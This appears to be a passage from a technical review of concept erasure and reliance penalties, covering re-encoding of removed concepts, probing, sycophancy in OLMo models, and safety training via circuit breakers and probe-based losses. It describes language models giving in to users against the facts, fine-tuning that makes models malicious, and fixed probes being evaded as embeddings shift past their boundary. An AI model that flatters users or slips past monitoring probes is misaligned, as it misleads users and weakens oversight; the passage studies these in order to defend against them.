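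All of these methods edit finished embeddings, but during fine-tuning the encoder is still learning and can respond to the removal. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an early case from 2018, in which Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to prevent a classifier from predicting a protected attribute. The attribute seemed protected during training, but new classifiers with the same architecture could often still extract it.

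### Why training rebuilds the concept

Fel and colleagues derive this response in a small linear model. The input x consists of wanted features x_c and one unwanted feature x_u, the concept. An encoder computes the embedding z = Wx. A fixed projection P = I − aaᵀ then removes a unit direction a that carries the concept, and the model outputs

ŷ = w·(Pz)

Both W and w continue to train. The projection is a substitute for a very strong orthogonality loss, since both force the component along a to zero.

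Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. P is symmetric, so the output equals (Pw)·(Wx), and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to W as (Pw)E(δx)ᵀ, where E denotes an average over examples. Now take the column W_u of W, which determines where the encoder writes the concept. Under gradient descent with very small steps it changes at the rate

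dW_u/dt = −E(δx_u) Pw

Pw is orthogonal to the removed direction a, so the component of W_u along a receives no gradient and never changes. This component holds the old encoding, which the projection keeps from reaching the output. Any new encoding grows along Pw, the direction the output already uses for the wanted features.

How fast the concept returns depends on how useful it is for the task. Suppose the model fitted the task well before the projection, with a coefficient β on the concept, and that x_u has variance 1 and is independent of the wanted features. Right after the projection, the output lacks the term βx_u, so E(δx_u) = −β. W_u then grows at the rate βPw, and the concept's coefficient in the output rises from zero at the rate β‖Pw‖². Neither β nor ‖Pw‖² is small at the start, so an exact projection does not delay the return. If the concept were useless for the task, β would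 be zero and W_u would not grow.

For example, let y = x_c + 2x_u, with a single wanted feature, W equal to the identity matrix and w = (1, 2). The projection removes a = (0, 1), which leaves Pw = (1, 0), so the output is x_c. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves W_u from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1), and the output becomes x_c + 0.2x_u. Training continues until the first entry of the embedding is proportional to x_c + 2x_u and the output is exactly what it was before the projection.

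The concept now shares its direction with the wanted feature, so removing it again leaves a larger error. If both features have variance 1, the first projection raised the mean squared error from 0 to 4. Projecting out the new encoding as well would also delete x_c and raise the error to 5, the same as always answering zero. A larger network can keep some of its wanted features in other directions. Fel and colleagues also find that the wanted and unwanted directions slowly move apart as the output weights change, so removing the concept soon after it returns leaves a larger error than removing it later.

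In a deeper network whose layers add their outputs to a running embedding, training pushes every layer below the projection in the same way to rebuild the concept. Only part of the last layer below the projection stays frozen. The exact result does not cover networks such as BERT, which normalise the embedding after each addition. In those networks too, the concept returns mainly because it helps with the task and the projection blocks only one way of supplying it.

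Neither Fel and colleagues nor Kaneko and Bollegala tested what this implies for Context-Debias. The method has no task loss, only the orthogonality loss and the preservation term, so its training does not reward a new encoding of the stereotype. That changes when someone combines the orthogonality loss with another objective, as *RedditBias* did with language modelling, or trains the debiased model on a task in which the stereotype helps.

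Short training runs may limit how much a removed concept returns if other features can partly replace it. Fel and colleagues analyze a concept that has correlation ρ with the wanted features. The model first recovers quickly, using both the concept and its substitutes, and then slowly shifts weight from the substitutes back to the concept. In their simplified solution with ρ = 0.95, training can be stopped when the model has recovered about 98% of the lost performance but relies on the concept only 53% as much as before. Without any correlation, the same recovery would require 86% of the original reliance.

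### Recomputing the direction

Fel and colleagues observed re-encoding when they trained all the weights of DINOv2 in their experiments with birds on land and water backgrounds. They again penalised the classifier's dependence on the background direction, which they estimated at the start of training.

When the penalized direction was held fixed, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background's difference-of-means vector rotated away from its initial direction. The classifier stopped responding to the old direction, but the encoder passed it background information along a new direction that the penalty did not cover.

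Recomputing the direction from the current model at regular intervals remedies this. In runs with ten random seeds, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update, where it stayed. With intervals of 500 or 5,000 steps, the classifier's dependence on the background fell sharply at each update and then grew again, and the temporary drops in accuracy after updates were larger than with 50-step intervals.

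Each update moves the penalty to the new direction, so the model loses access to the background again and can again lower the task loss by rebuilding it. The interval between updates therefore has to be short compared with the time the model needs to rebuild the concept. That time depends on the learning rate and on how much the penalty reduces task performance. An interval of fifty steps worked at an encoder learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but this is not a general recommendation.

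Frequent updates sometimes did remove information about the concept. Under one version of the penalty, which includes the embedding's own component along the concept direction, the AUROC of newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes on DINOv2 fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe's AUROC was never more than 0.02 higher than the linear probe's, so the lost information had probably not moved into a nonlinear form. In ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, the background stayed linearly readable throughout under the same penalty.

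Wanted and unwanted features also mixed, as predicted. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, the method that equalises the groups' average embeddings with the smallest possible change, to the last layer and recomputed it at every step. In the embeddings just before removal, the cosine between the background direction and the direction separating the two kinds of bird rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2, so each new removal took away more information about the bird. Mixing is not inevitable, however, since the corresponding cosines stayed below 0.1 in an experiment on a language model's tendency to agree with its user.

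### How equal averages can hide a concept

Recomputing a linear removal often enough can stop linear probes from detecting a concept that is still present. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at an intermediate layer of DINOv2 and continued training the whole network. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the concept again.

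For example, let the concept s and a wanted feature c each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the embedding be (c, cs). This is a product code because its second entry is the product of c and s.

| c | s | Embedding | Product of the two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

For each value of s, the average embedding is (0, 0), so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the covariance between the two entries is 1 when s = 1 and −1 when s = −1, so the two groups spread along different diagonals. Multiplying the entries gives sc², which equals s because c² = 1.

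The next layer of a network can do this easily. A ReLU unit, a common building block, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an embedding (p, q), the quantity

ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) − 1

equals s in all four cases. Two units are enough to turn the hidden concept back into one that a linear probe can read, which fits the recovery within two layers of DINOv2.

Such codes do not have to be learned from nothing. A ReLU unit that receives the sum of c and s computes

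ReLU(c + s) = ½(1 + c + s + cs)

which one can check for the four combinations. Removing everything linear in s leaves ½(1 + c + cs), so the product is still there. Fel and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with random weights, where a nonlinear probe recovered most of the concept immediately after a linear removal. Training then strengthens the code and teaches later layers to use it.

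The evidence for DINOv2 is less specific. LEACE equalised the averages for land and water backgrounds, but their covariances kept different orientations. A product code would leave this pattern, and so could other codes. Some of the nonlinear information was probably there before LEACE, so the AUROC of 0.98 does not measure how much training added.

### Slow and frequent updates

Fel and colleagues studied whether a removed concept returns in linear or nonlinear form, using a small network with one ReLU layer below the projection and one above it. The network predicts a yes-or-no label from six wanted features and one concept, all independent. They trained it normally, projected out the concept's direction, and then trained it for another 6,000 steps while recomputing the direction at different intervals.

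The table shows the share of the concept's variance that probes could explain (R²) and the network's accuracy immediately after a fresh removal. If the network depends on a linear encoding of the concept, this accuracy should fall to or below the best level possible without the concept. The first two rows come from a single run per setting and the last two from five runs. The two experiments used different versions of the task, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

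| Direction recomputed | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² | Accuracy after a fresh removal | Best without concept | Best with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20, 50 or 100 steps | 0.90–0.93 | – | about 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Never | 1.00 | – | 0.57–0.60 | 0.608 | 0.792 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.12–0.27 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.608 | 0.792 |

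When the removed direction is updated slowly, the network can rebuild a linear encoding of the concept before the next removal. The new encoding shares its direction with wanted features, so removing it lowers accuracy below what a model without the concept could achieve. In the runs where the direction never changed, this damage was greatest in the first 1,000 steps, when accuracy was 0.42 to 0.56.

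With frequent updates, each removal resets the linear encoding but not the nonlinear one, which keeps growing. It grows slowly at first because strengthening the encoding barely lowers the loss until the layer above can decode it, and learning to decode a weak encoding doesn't help much either. Once the encoding and the layer's ability to decode it have both developed, the network uses the concept almost as well as before, and another linear removal makes no difference.

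The two experiments gave different results for an interval of 20 steps. In the single run, the concept returned linearly. In the five-run experiment, it also returned linearly for the first few hundred steps, but in every run the network had switched to the nonlinear code after 600 to 800 steps. The general pattern is credible, but the boundary between linear and nonlinear return evidently depends on details of the setup.

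The network needs a nonlinear layer above the projection to use this code. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer and fed the projected embedding directly into a linear output, accuracy fell to 0.50–0.51. The product was still present, but the output could not use it, and repeated removals had destroyed the wanted features. A linear removal is therefore safer at the last layer, below a linear classifier, than in the middle of a network. Even at the last layer, it offers no protection against a nonlinear classifier later trained on the embeddings.

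### Levels of testing

A failed probe can mean that the concept is gone, has moved or has changed form, and it takes several probes to tell which. Fel and colleagues order the tests by how much the tester may change from the original probe. The last column lists debiasing studies that used each kind of test. It also includes *Amnesic Probing*, which removed linguistic properties.

| Test | What may change | What it can find | Earlier use |
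|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | nothing | a concept still in its old direction | Bolukbasi and colleagues (analogies to "she" and "he") |
| Refitted linear probe | the direction | a concept that has moved | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| Nonlinear probe | the direction and the type of probe | a concept in a nonlinear code | Gonen and Goldberg; Ravfogel and colleagues; Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| Probe at another layer | the layer as well | a concept that other layers hold or decode | *Amnesic Probing*; Zakizadeh and Pilehvar |

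A fifth level uses a separate model to look for the concept in the original model's input or output. This can detect whether the concept is present in a text, but not whether the original model represents it internally.

A later layer computes its embeddings from those of earlier layers, so if a probe detects the concept there, the information must have passed through the tested layer in some form. That form may have been too complicated for the earlier probe to detect. In a language model, the information may also have passed through the embedding of a neighbouring word.

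Kaneko and Bollegala did not refit a probe to the debiased models. Their evidence that Context-Debias removes gender comes from SEAT, a natural language inference test, and cosines with the attribute vectors. SEAT and the cosines measure similarity to gendered words or sentences chosen in advance, so they would miss a stereotype of "nurse" that training had moved to a direction orthogonal to all of those. The inference test measures behavior and can detect a re-encoded stereotype, but only if the stereotype affects that task.

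Evaluations at the time commonly relied on SEAT. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) notes that SentenceDebias was also evaluated mainly with SEAT, and found that SEAT results for BERT become erratic when the test sentences contain more context. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar later probed models trained with Context-Debias, but on biographies, which usually state the person's gender. Nobody has run the full series of tests on the stereotypes the method is meant to remove.

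For those stereotypes, passing the nonlinear test may not be a sensible goal, because a flexible enough probe can recover the stereotype from any embedding that still identifies the profession. A more realistic standard is a refitted linear probe, tested on professions it has not seen. The nonlinear test suits cases where the concept isn't determined by information the embedding has to keep, such as the gender of a job applicant whose text gives few clues to it.

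Probes also need a check on behavior, because information can remain in an embedding without affecting the output. Based on the small network, one such check is to remove the concept again with a newly estimated direction and measure task performance immediately afterwards. If performance stays above the best level possible without the concept, the model is still using the concept in a form that the removal does not reach. That level is unknown for gender in real text, but one can still measure how differently the model treats men and women before and after the second removal. If the difference persists when linear probes cannot detect gender, a nonlinear encoding is a likely cause, although bias in the classifier's training labels could have the same effect.

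## Making a model ignore a concept instead of removing it

A résumé screener is a model that scores job applicants from the text of their applications. Its embeddings may well represent gender, because names, pronouns and hobbies give clues to it. This matters to the applicant only if the score depends on gender. Fel and colleagues therefore separate what a model represents from what it relies on, and penalise the reliance. Finding out whether the score would change if the gender did requires examining the model's computation, because reading the résumé can only show that it mentions gender.

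### What the weaker demand allows

In the earlier example, 90% of women are nurses and 10% are engineers, with the reverse among men. Perfect erasure of gender limited the accuracy of predicting occupation to 60%. Forbidding a model only from relying on gender does not impose this limit. Let an embedding be (g, o), where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and o is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. The score s = o identifies every nurse and does not change when g changes and o stays fixed. The embedding also keeps gender available for other outputs, such as the choice of pronoun in a reference letter.

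Part of this gain comes from setting a weaker requirement. The score does not rely on g, but it still averages 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men. If the scores themselves must be independent of gender, the 60% limit still applies. A new classifier trained on the same embeddings can also use gender again. A reliance rule therefore suits developers who control the output, but erasure is a better fit if they pass the embeddings on to others.

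### The reliance penalty

Let s(z) be an output computed from the embedding z, such as the screener's score. Its gradient ∇s shows how fast the output changes with each entry of z, so ∇s·v is the rate of change along the concept direction v. The reliance penalty is the square of this rate, averaged over examples:

(∇s(z)·v)²

For a linear output s = w·z + b, the gradient is w for every z, so the penalty is (w·v)², which is zero exactly when w is orthogonal to v. This penalty is the orthogonality loss with the output's weights in place of the embedding.

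For example, let the concept direction be v = (1, 0), the embedding z = (3, 4), the output weights w = (2, 1) and the bias b = 0, so the output w · z + b is 10. The reliance penalty is (w · v)² = 2² = 4. Removing the component of w along v gives w = (0, 1), which changes the output to 4 and leaves z unchanged. The orthogonality loss is (z · v)² = 3² = 9. Removing the component of z along v gives z = (0, 4), and the output with the original w is also 4. A different output with weights (1, 0) would still be 3 after the change to w, but 0 after the change to z.

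If one of the best solutions to the task ignores the concept, training with the penalty leads to that solution at any penalty strength. If using the concept improves predictions, the penalty reduces the model's reliance on it but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the target is x_c + 2x_u, where x_u is the concept and the two features are independent with variance 1. If the model gives the concept a coefficient of k, the error plus the penalty is (2 − k)² + λk², where λ is the penalty strength. This sum is lowest at k = 2/(1 + λ), so the model keeps half of its original reliance on the concept when λ is 1 and a tenth when λ is 9.

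A reliance penalty also needs an output to act on, so it has to be part of the training for each task. Context-Debias can debias BERT before anyone has chosen a task.

### Seven versions of the penalty

Fel and colleagues compare seven measures of reliance, each squared. The last column gives the average penalty for a linear output, where a = z·v is the embedding's component along the concept direction.

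| Version | What it measures | Penalty for a linear output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s·v | (w·v)² |
| SmoothGrad | ∇s·v averaged over noisy copies of z | (w·v)² |
| Noise | the change in s after adding random noise of variance σ² along v | σ²(w·v)² |
| Gradient × Input | (∇s·v)(z·v) | mean of a² × (w·v)² |
| Deletion | the change in s after removing the component along v | mean of a² × (w·v)² |
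| Integrated Gradients | z·v times the average of ∇s·v as the component grows from 0 to its full size | mean of a² × (w·v)² |
| Shuffle | the change in s after replacing the component with another example's | 2 × variance of a × (w·v)² |

If the embeddings are fixed and vary along v, all seven penalties are zero exactly when w·v = 0, and they differ only in scale. Integrated Gradients and Deletion measure the same quantity even for nonlinear outputs, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change.

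Other versions can disagree when the output is nonlinear. For example, the output 1/(1 + e^(−10a)) rises steeply from 0 to 1 as a passes zero. If a is 1 for women and −1 for men, the curve is almost flat at both values, with a slope of about 0.0005, so the Gradient penalty is close to zero. Yet swapping a woman's component for a man's changes the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Shuffle detects this dependence because it compares values that occur in the data.

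### An earlier form, and limiting the penalty to one output

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues had already used the Gradient version in *From Hope to Safety* (2023) to correct image classifiers that had learned misleading cues. They added artificial cues to three datasets: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a nearly invisible message in photographs of skin lesions, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. A fourth dataset, CelebA, had a natural cue, because people wearing collars were rarely blond.

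The table shows accuracy for EfficientNet-B0, one of the three networks, first on clean test images and then on images with the cue. "Projection" corrects each embedding at test time by setting its component along v to the average for clean images.

| Dataset | No correction | Projection | Reliance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin lesions | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
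| ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

The penalty had the best or joint best accuracy on images with the cue in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. The EfficientNet results make it look somewhat better than it is, since with VGG-16 projection came within 0.3 points of it on two datasets. The penalty also reduced accuracy on clean images, by as much as 5.5 points for skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues suggest this happens because the cue shares directions with useful features. Training took about 20% longer with VGG-16 because the penalty requires second derivatives.

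They also tested whether the concept stays available for legitimate uses. In their ImageNet data, the timestamp wrongly indicated a tench, a kind of fish, but similar features help to recognise a digital clock. Penalising only the "tench" output preserved accuracy on clock-like classes, while projection and training with the cue added to every image both lowered it. This is the clearest evidence that a reliance penalty can preserve other uses of a concept, although they tested only one cue and one intended exception.

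Fel and colleagues instead apply the penalty only in certain contexts, multiplying it by an indicator that is 1 when the model's own features show that the context is present and 0 otherwise. They used one such rule to train a golf-ball classifier to rely on the tee when there is one and on the ball otherwise. In images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the output by about 27%, and hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. A similar rule could penalise reliance on gender only where the text does not state it. This would separate stereotype from fact, which an orthogonality loss cannot do, but Fel and colleagues tested such rules only on images.

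### Results on birds

In the bird data described earlier, the background predicts every training label, so training on those labels doesn't favor using the bird over the background. Fel and colleagues applied the seven penalties to DINOv2 in three settings and compared them with three methods that remove the concept from the embedding: projection, LEACE and iterative nullspace projection. When the encoder was trainable, they recomputed the background direction every 100 steps to counter re-encoding. The last two columns show how well the original background direction still detected the background.

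| Setting | Worst-group accuracy with the penalties | Detection after the penalties | Detection after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | above 94% | unchanged | near chance |
| Trainable, last layer | 93–97.7% | AUROC near 1 for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Noise; towards chance for the most accurate penalties | near chance |
| Trainable, layer 9 | 85.9–93.8% | AUROC 0.98–1 for all | near chance |

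Ordinary training reached 51.6% with a trainable encoder, so every penalty helped a great deal. With a frozen encoder, the removal methods were about as accurate as the penalties, but the penalties kept the background readable. At layer 9, the penalties were also more accurate than the removal methods. Shuffle was the best penalty at 93.8%, and Gradient × Input was the worst at 85.9%.

At the last layer, the penalties that gave the highest accuracy were among those that kept even a newly fitted nonlinear probe from recovering the background. Keeping the concept may therefore lower accuracy by a few points, though the differences between penalties are small and the results are averages of only three runs.

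### Why a reliance penalty can still erase

Gradient × Input penalises (∇s·v)²(z·v)², where ∇s·v is the output's reliance on the concept and z·v is the embedding's component along the concept direction. For a fixed reliance, this is an orthogonality loss on the embedding, weighted by the square of the reliance. If ∇s·v = 2 and z·v = 3, the penalty is 36. Its derivative is 2 × 2 × 3² = 36 with respect to the reliance and 2 × 2² × 3 = 24 with respect to the component. Training therefore pushes both the output's reliance on the concept and the encoder's representation of it towards zero, and the penalty is zero when either one reaches zero.

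Deletion and Integrated Gradients have the same loophole. Shuffle also has it in principle, because if the encoder gives every example the same component, swapping components changes nothing. The Gradient version does not contain z·v. When the output is linear or built from ReLU units, this version gives the encoder no gradient, so any change in the embedding must come from the task loss.

Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling the gradient that reaches the encoder through z·v. When they scaled it down enough, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical scaling factor, the original probe abruptly stopped working, and this critical factor was lower for stronger penalties. If this gradient is blocked entirely, Gradient × Input can reduce reliance on the background without directly rewarding its erasure.

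Even without the block, the penalty may not erase the concept. In the runs with frequent updates from the previous section, the same kind of penalty removed only part of the background information from DINOv2 and left the background readable in ResNet-50. Finding out what happened to the concept therefore requires probing the trained model, since the penalty's name is not a reliable guide.

### Sycophancy in language models

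Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Fel and colleagues measured one form of it with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. After the model answers, the user objects, for example by saying the answer is incorrect and asking the model to acknowledge the mistake. The score is the share of answers the model then changes.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced the setting, which is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of training OLMo, a family of open language models. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. For OLMo 3, most of the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Sycophancy rose sharply at this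 stage, apparently because the larger Qwen3 model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one and training on the contrast passes this difference to OLMo 3.

The training data show almost no sign of this. A language model acting as judge marked less than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected responses than preferred ones. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe scored highest helped only slightly. Because the data contain little to correct, this case is a good test for a penalty on the model's internals.

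For the 7-billion-parameter model, Fel and colleagues used conversations in which it had answered correctly and then been challenged. It abandoned its correct answer in 2,217 of them and kept it in 2,489. They computed the sycophancy direction as the difference between the average embeddings of these two groups of replies at layer 17 of 32. They then ran DPO on about 125,000 unchanged preference pairs with the Gradient × Input penalty. The output s was the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one.

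With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the average score on six benchmarks stayed close to that of ordinary DPO. Data filtering, a penalty on the reward, and training prompts that ask for sycophancy did little better than a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only because the model learns less of everything. The original penalty also worked in OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, at strengths between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model because DPO raised its sycophancy less, so the uncertainty is larger relative to the effect.

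Shuffle and Noise failed here, although all versions are equivalent for linear outputs and Shuffle did best at DINOv2's intermediate layer. This complicates the idea that the model learned to ignore a concept. Fel and colleagues suspect that Shuffle and Noise need some visible trace of the behavior in the data, but they did not test this.

It is also surprising that the model mainly changed how it computes the embedding, and hardly at all how the later layers use it. When the researchers copied layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model, single layers below the penalty recovered up to 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, and five adjacent layers ending around layer 17 recovered up to 76%. Layers above the penalty recovered nothing. For a linear output, the Gradient penalty constrains how the output uses the embedding, but in this network Gradient × Input evidently acted through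 the encoder.

The concept nevertheless remained readable. During training, the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while that of a newly fitted linear probe stayed at 1. The test used 96 pairs of templated replies, such as "I stand corrected" and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response", and covered only one training run. In this test, the embeddings still distinguished replies that give in from replies that don't. A developer would want to detect from the embedding that the model is about to give in, which is harder.

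The behavioural score has a gap too. It counts changed answers, so a model that rejected every correction, including justified ones, would do perfectly.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects a concept out of the embeddings while a model learns a new task. This is meant to keep the model from learning to use the concept, so that it can later run without the projection. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other methods that intervene during training to remove the incentive to learn an unwanted concept.

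Suppose a linear output layer takes the embedding (c, u), where c is the wanted feature and u is the concept. The two are always equal in the training data, and the target is c. Starting from weights (0, 0), ordinary gradient descent on the squared error arrives at (0.5, 0.5), so the output depends on both. If u is projected out during training, the weight on u receives no gradient and stays at 0, and training arrives at (1, 0). The output therefore still does not depend on u after the projection is removed.

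Ablation during fine-tuning can prevent a model from acquiring a dependence on a concept, but it does not by itself remove an existing one, such as a stereotype from pretraining. By the same algebra, if the weight on u is already 0.5 before training, the projection keeps it there and training ends at (1, 0.5). When the projection is lifted, the model relies on u again and outputs 1.5 instead of 1. A reliance penalty would have pushed the 0.5 towards zero.

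If the layers below the projection are trainable, they can also re-encode the concept in another direction, as in the previous section. While the projection is active, it prevents every output from using the concept, so this method cannot make the exception for digital clocks that the class-specific penalty allows.

Preventative steering, a closely related method, adds the concept direction to the embeddings during fine-tuning and stops afterwards. Because the concept is already supplied, strengthening it does less to reduce the training loss. The method did moderately well in the sycophancy experiment. A linear output with a free bias could cancel the constant addition by adjusting that bias, as Fel and colleagues point out, so any protection has to come from other parts of the training process.

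Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured how steering affects what else a model learns. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, the model's malice was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. But when the training answers were also in capital letters, a harmless habit the model should have learned, steering cut the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

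Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found a similar drawback. Steering kept narrow training on bad examples from making a model misbehave more broadly, but in reinforcement learning it could prevent the model from learning its task at all. Steering and ablation intervene differently, so these drawbacks may not carry over to ablation. Because of them, though, a test of any such method should include something harmless that the model is supposed to learn from the same data.

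## Penalising harmful and dishonest directions in language models

Safety training can use the same two-part objective as Context-Debias, with one term that penalises a direction and another that preserves other information, but it aims to change what the model writes. The concept may have to stay in the embeddings, because a model needs to recognise a harmful request to decline it. Researchers therefore have to judge the result mainly by the model's answers.

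### Representation rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced an early version called representation rerouting. It compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that has trainable adapters. For harmful answers x, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(E(x), E⁰(x)))

where E⁰(x) is the original model's embedding and E(x) the new one. For ordinary conversations, a preservation term penalises the distance between the two:

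L_r = ‖E(x) − E⁰(x)‖

At the start of training, all the weight is on the first term. It then shifts gradually until the two terms have equal weight.

This method trains each harmful embedding to become orthogonal to its own earlier value, without estimating a concept direction. An embedding that started at (3, 4) has zero loss at (−4, 3), and also at (−3, −4) because the ReLU sets negative cosines to zero. The loss penalises everything in the original embedding, including topic and grammar, much as the raw attribute averages in Context-Debias do. That matters less here because the goal is to make the embedding useless for continuing a harmful answer.

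As with the cosine version of the orthogonality loss, an embedding can lower this loss by getting longer without changing its old component. Zou and colleagues did not control the length of the embeddings and found that it often increased greatly.

The method was tested on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B under ten conditions, nine of which involved deliberate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama. Average scores on a set of general benchmarks fell by at most half a point. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama.

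A monitor achieved much of this without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect harmful text from the embeddings, and stopped the answer when it detected any. The monitor raised about as many false alarms as rerouting and reduced average compliance over five conditions to 14.3% in Mistral and 6.8% in Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers in this test did not know about the monitor, so it might do worse in practice.

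*X-Boundary* (2025) reports that rerouting separates safe embeddings from harmful ones imprecisely. The embeddings of some safe requests that resemble harmful ones end up among the harmful embeddings, and the model refuses these requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that rerouting complements the removal of dangerous material from the pretraining data.

### A hinge loss on probe scores

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, returned to an explicit direction, the weight vector w of a probe. The probe gives each token's embedding h a score z = w·h + b, which is positive if the text seems harmful. The loss is

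L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β KL(p_base‖p)

The first part is a hinge loss, which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. The second is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless instructions close to the original ones.

For w = (1, 0), b = 0 and h = (3, 4), the score is 3 and the hinge loss is 4. The gradient with respect to h is w until the score reaches −1, where the loss is zero. If training could change h directly, each update with a step size of 0.1 would lower the first entry by 0.1, so it would reach −1 after 40 updates. An orthogonality loss would shrink the entry towards zero without crossing it, but the hinge loss has to push it below zero because the probe separates harmful from harmless text at a score of zero.

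Libon and colleagues trained two models that already complied readily with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behavior. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Training ran for up to 50 updates. In each update, the model wrote its own answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token at layer 19. They either kept the probe fixed or trained it further after every update, using the current model's embeddings of the labelled answers.

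They also tried 16 probes at once, reading nonlinear features of the embedding. An embedding counts as harmless only if all 16 probes agree.

The table shows harmfulness on 40 held-out prompts from the ClearHarm dataset, scored from 0 to 1 by another language model. Utility is the average percentage score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following.

| Model and probes | Harmfulness | Utility |
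|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.73 | 46.7 |
| One probe, fixed | 0.61 | 47.7 |
| One probe, refitted | 0.06 | 45.0 |
| 16 probes, fixed | 0.67 | 47.3 |
| 16 probes, refitted | 0.01 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, before training | 0.76 | 56.3 |
| One probe, fixed | 0.53 | 55.3 |
| One probe, refitted | 0.22 | 54.3 |
| 16 probes, fixed | 0.63 | 55.3 |
| 16 probes, refitted | 0.05 | 56.3 |

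Refitting accounted for most of the effect. The utility figures are less impressive than they look because Libon and colleagues considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original utility, and chose the least harmful of these. The three tests also have only 485 questions in total, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

With fixed probes, the hinge loss fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful. The embeddings of harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction across the probe's boundary. Subtracting the same multiple of w from every embedding has this effect, because it lowers all the scores equally and keeps the two kinds of text the same distance apart. A refitted probe places its boundary between them again, so such a shift no longer reduces the loss. During training, the refitted probe's weight vector turned by up to about 90°.

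New linear probes could still detect harmfulness after this training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before it. By contrast, in the small network that Fel and colleagues studied, frequent updates pushed the concept into a nonlinear code. A plausible reason for the difference is that the concept was useful for that network's task, whereas no part of the objective here rewards harmful answers. The test also used answers from a dataset, and a model that no longer writes harmful text may still represent the harmfulness of text it reads.

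### What the trained models write

Although the models became less harmful, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts from the selected models with refitted probes. The hinge loss penalises bad answers without specifying what the model should say instead. Some answers changed the subject or contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken.

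Further training also undid much of the gain. Libon and colleagues took the Llama model trained against 16 refitted probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations. Its harmfulness, as scored by a newer judge, rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Debiased encoder models likewise lost much of their advantage after training on a new task.

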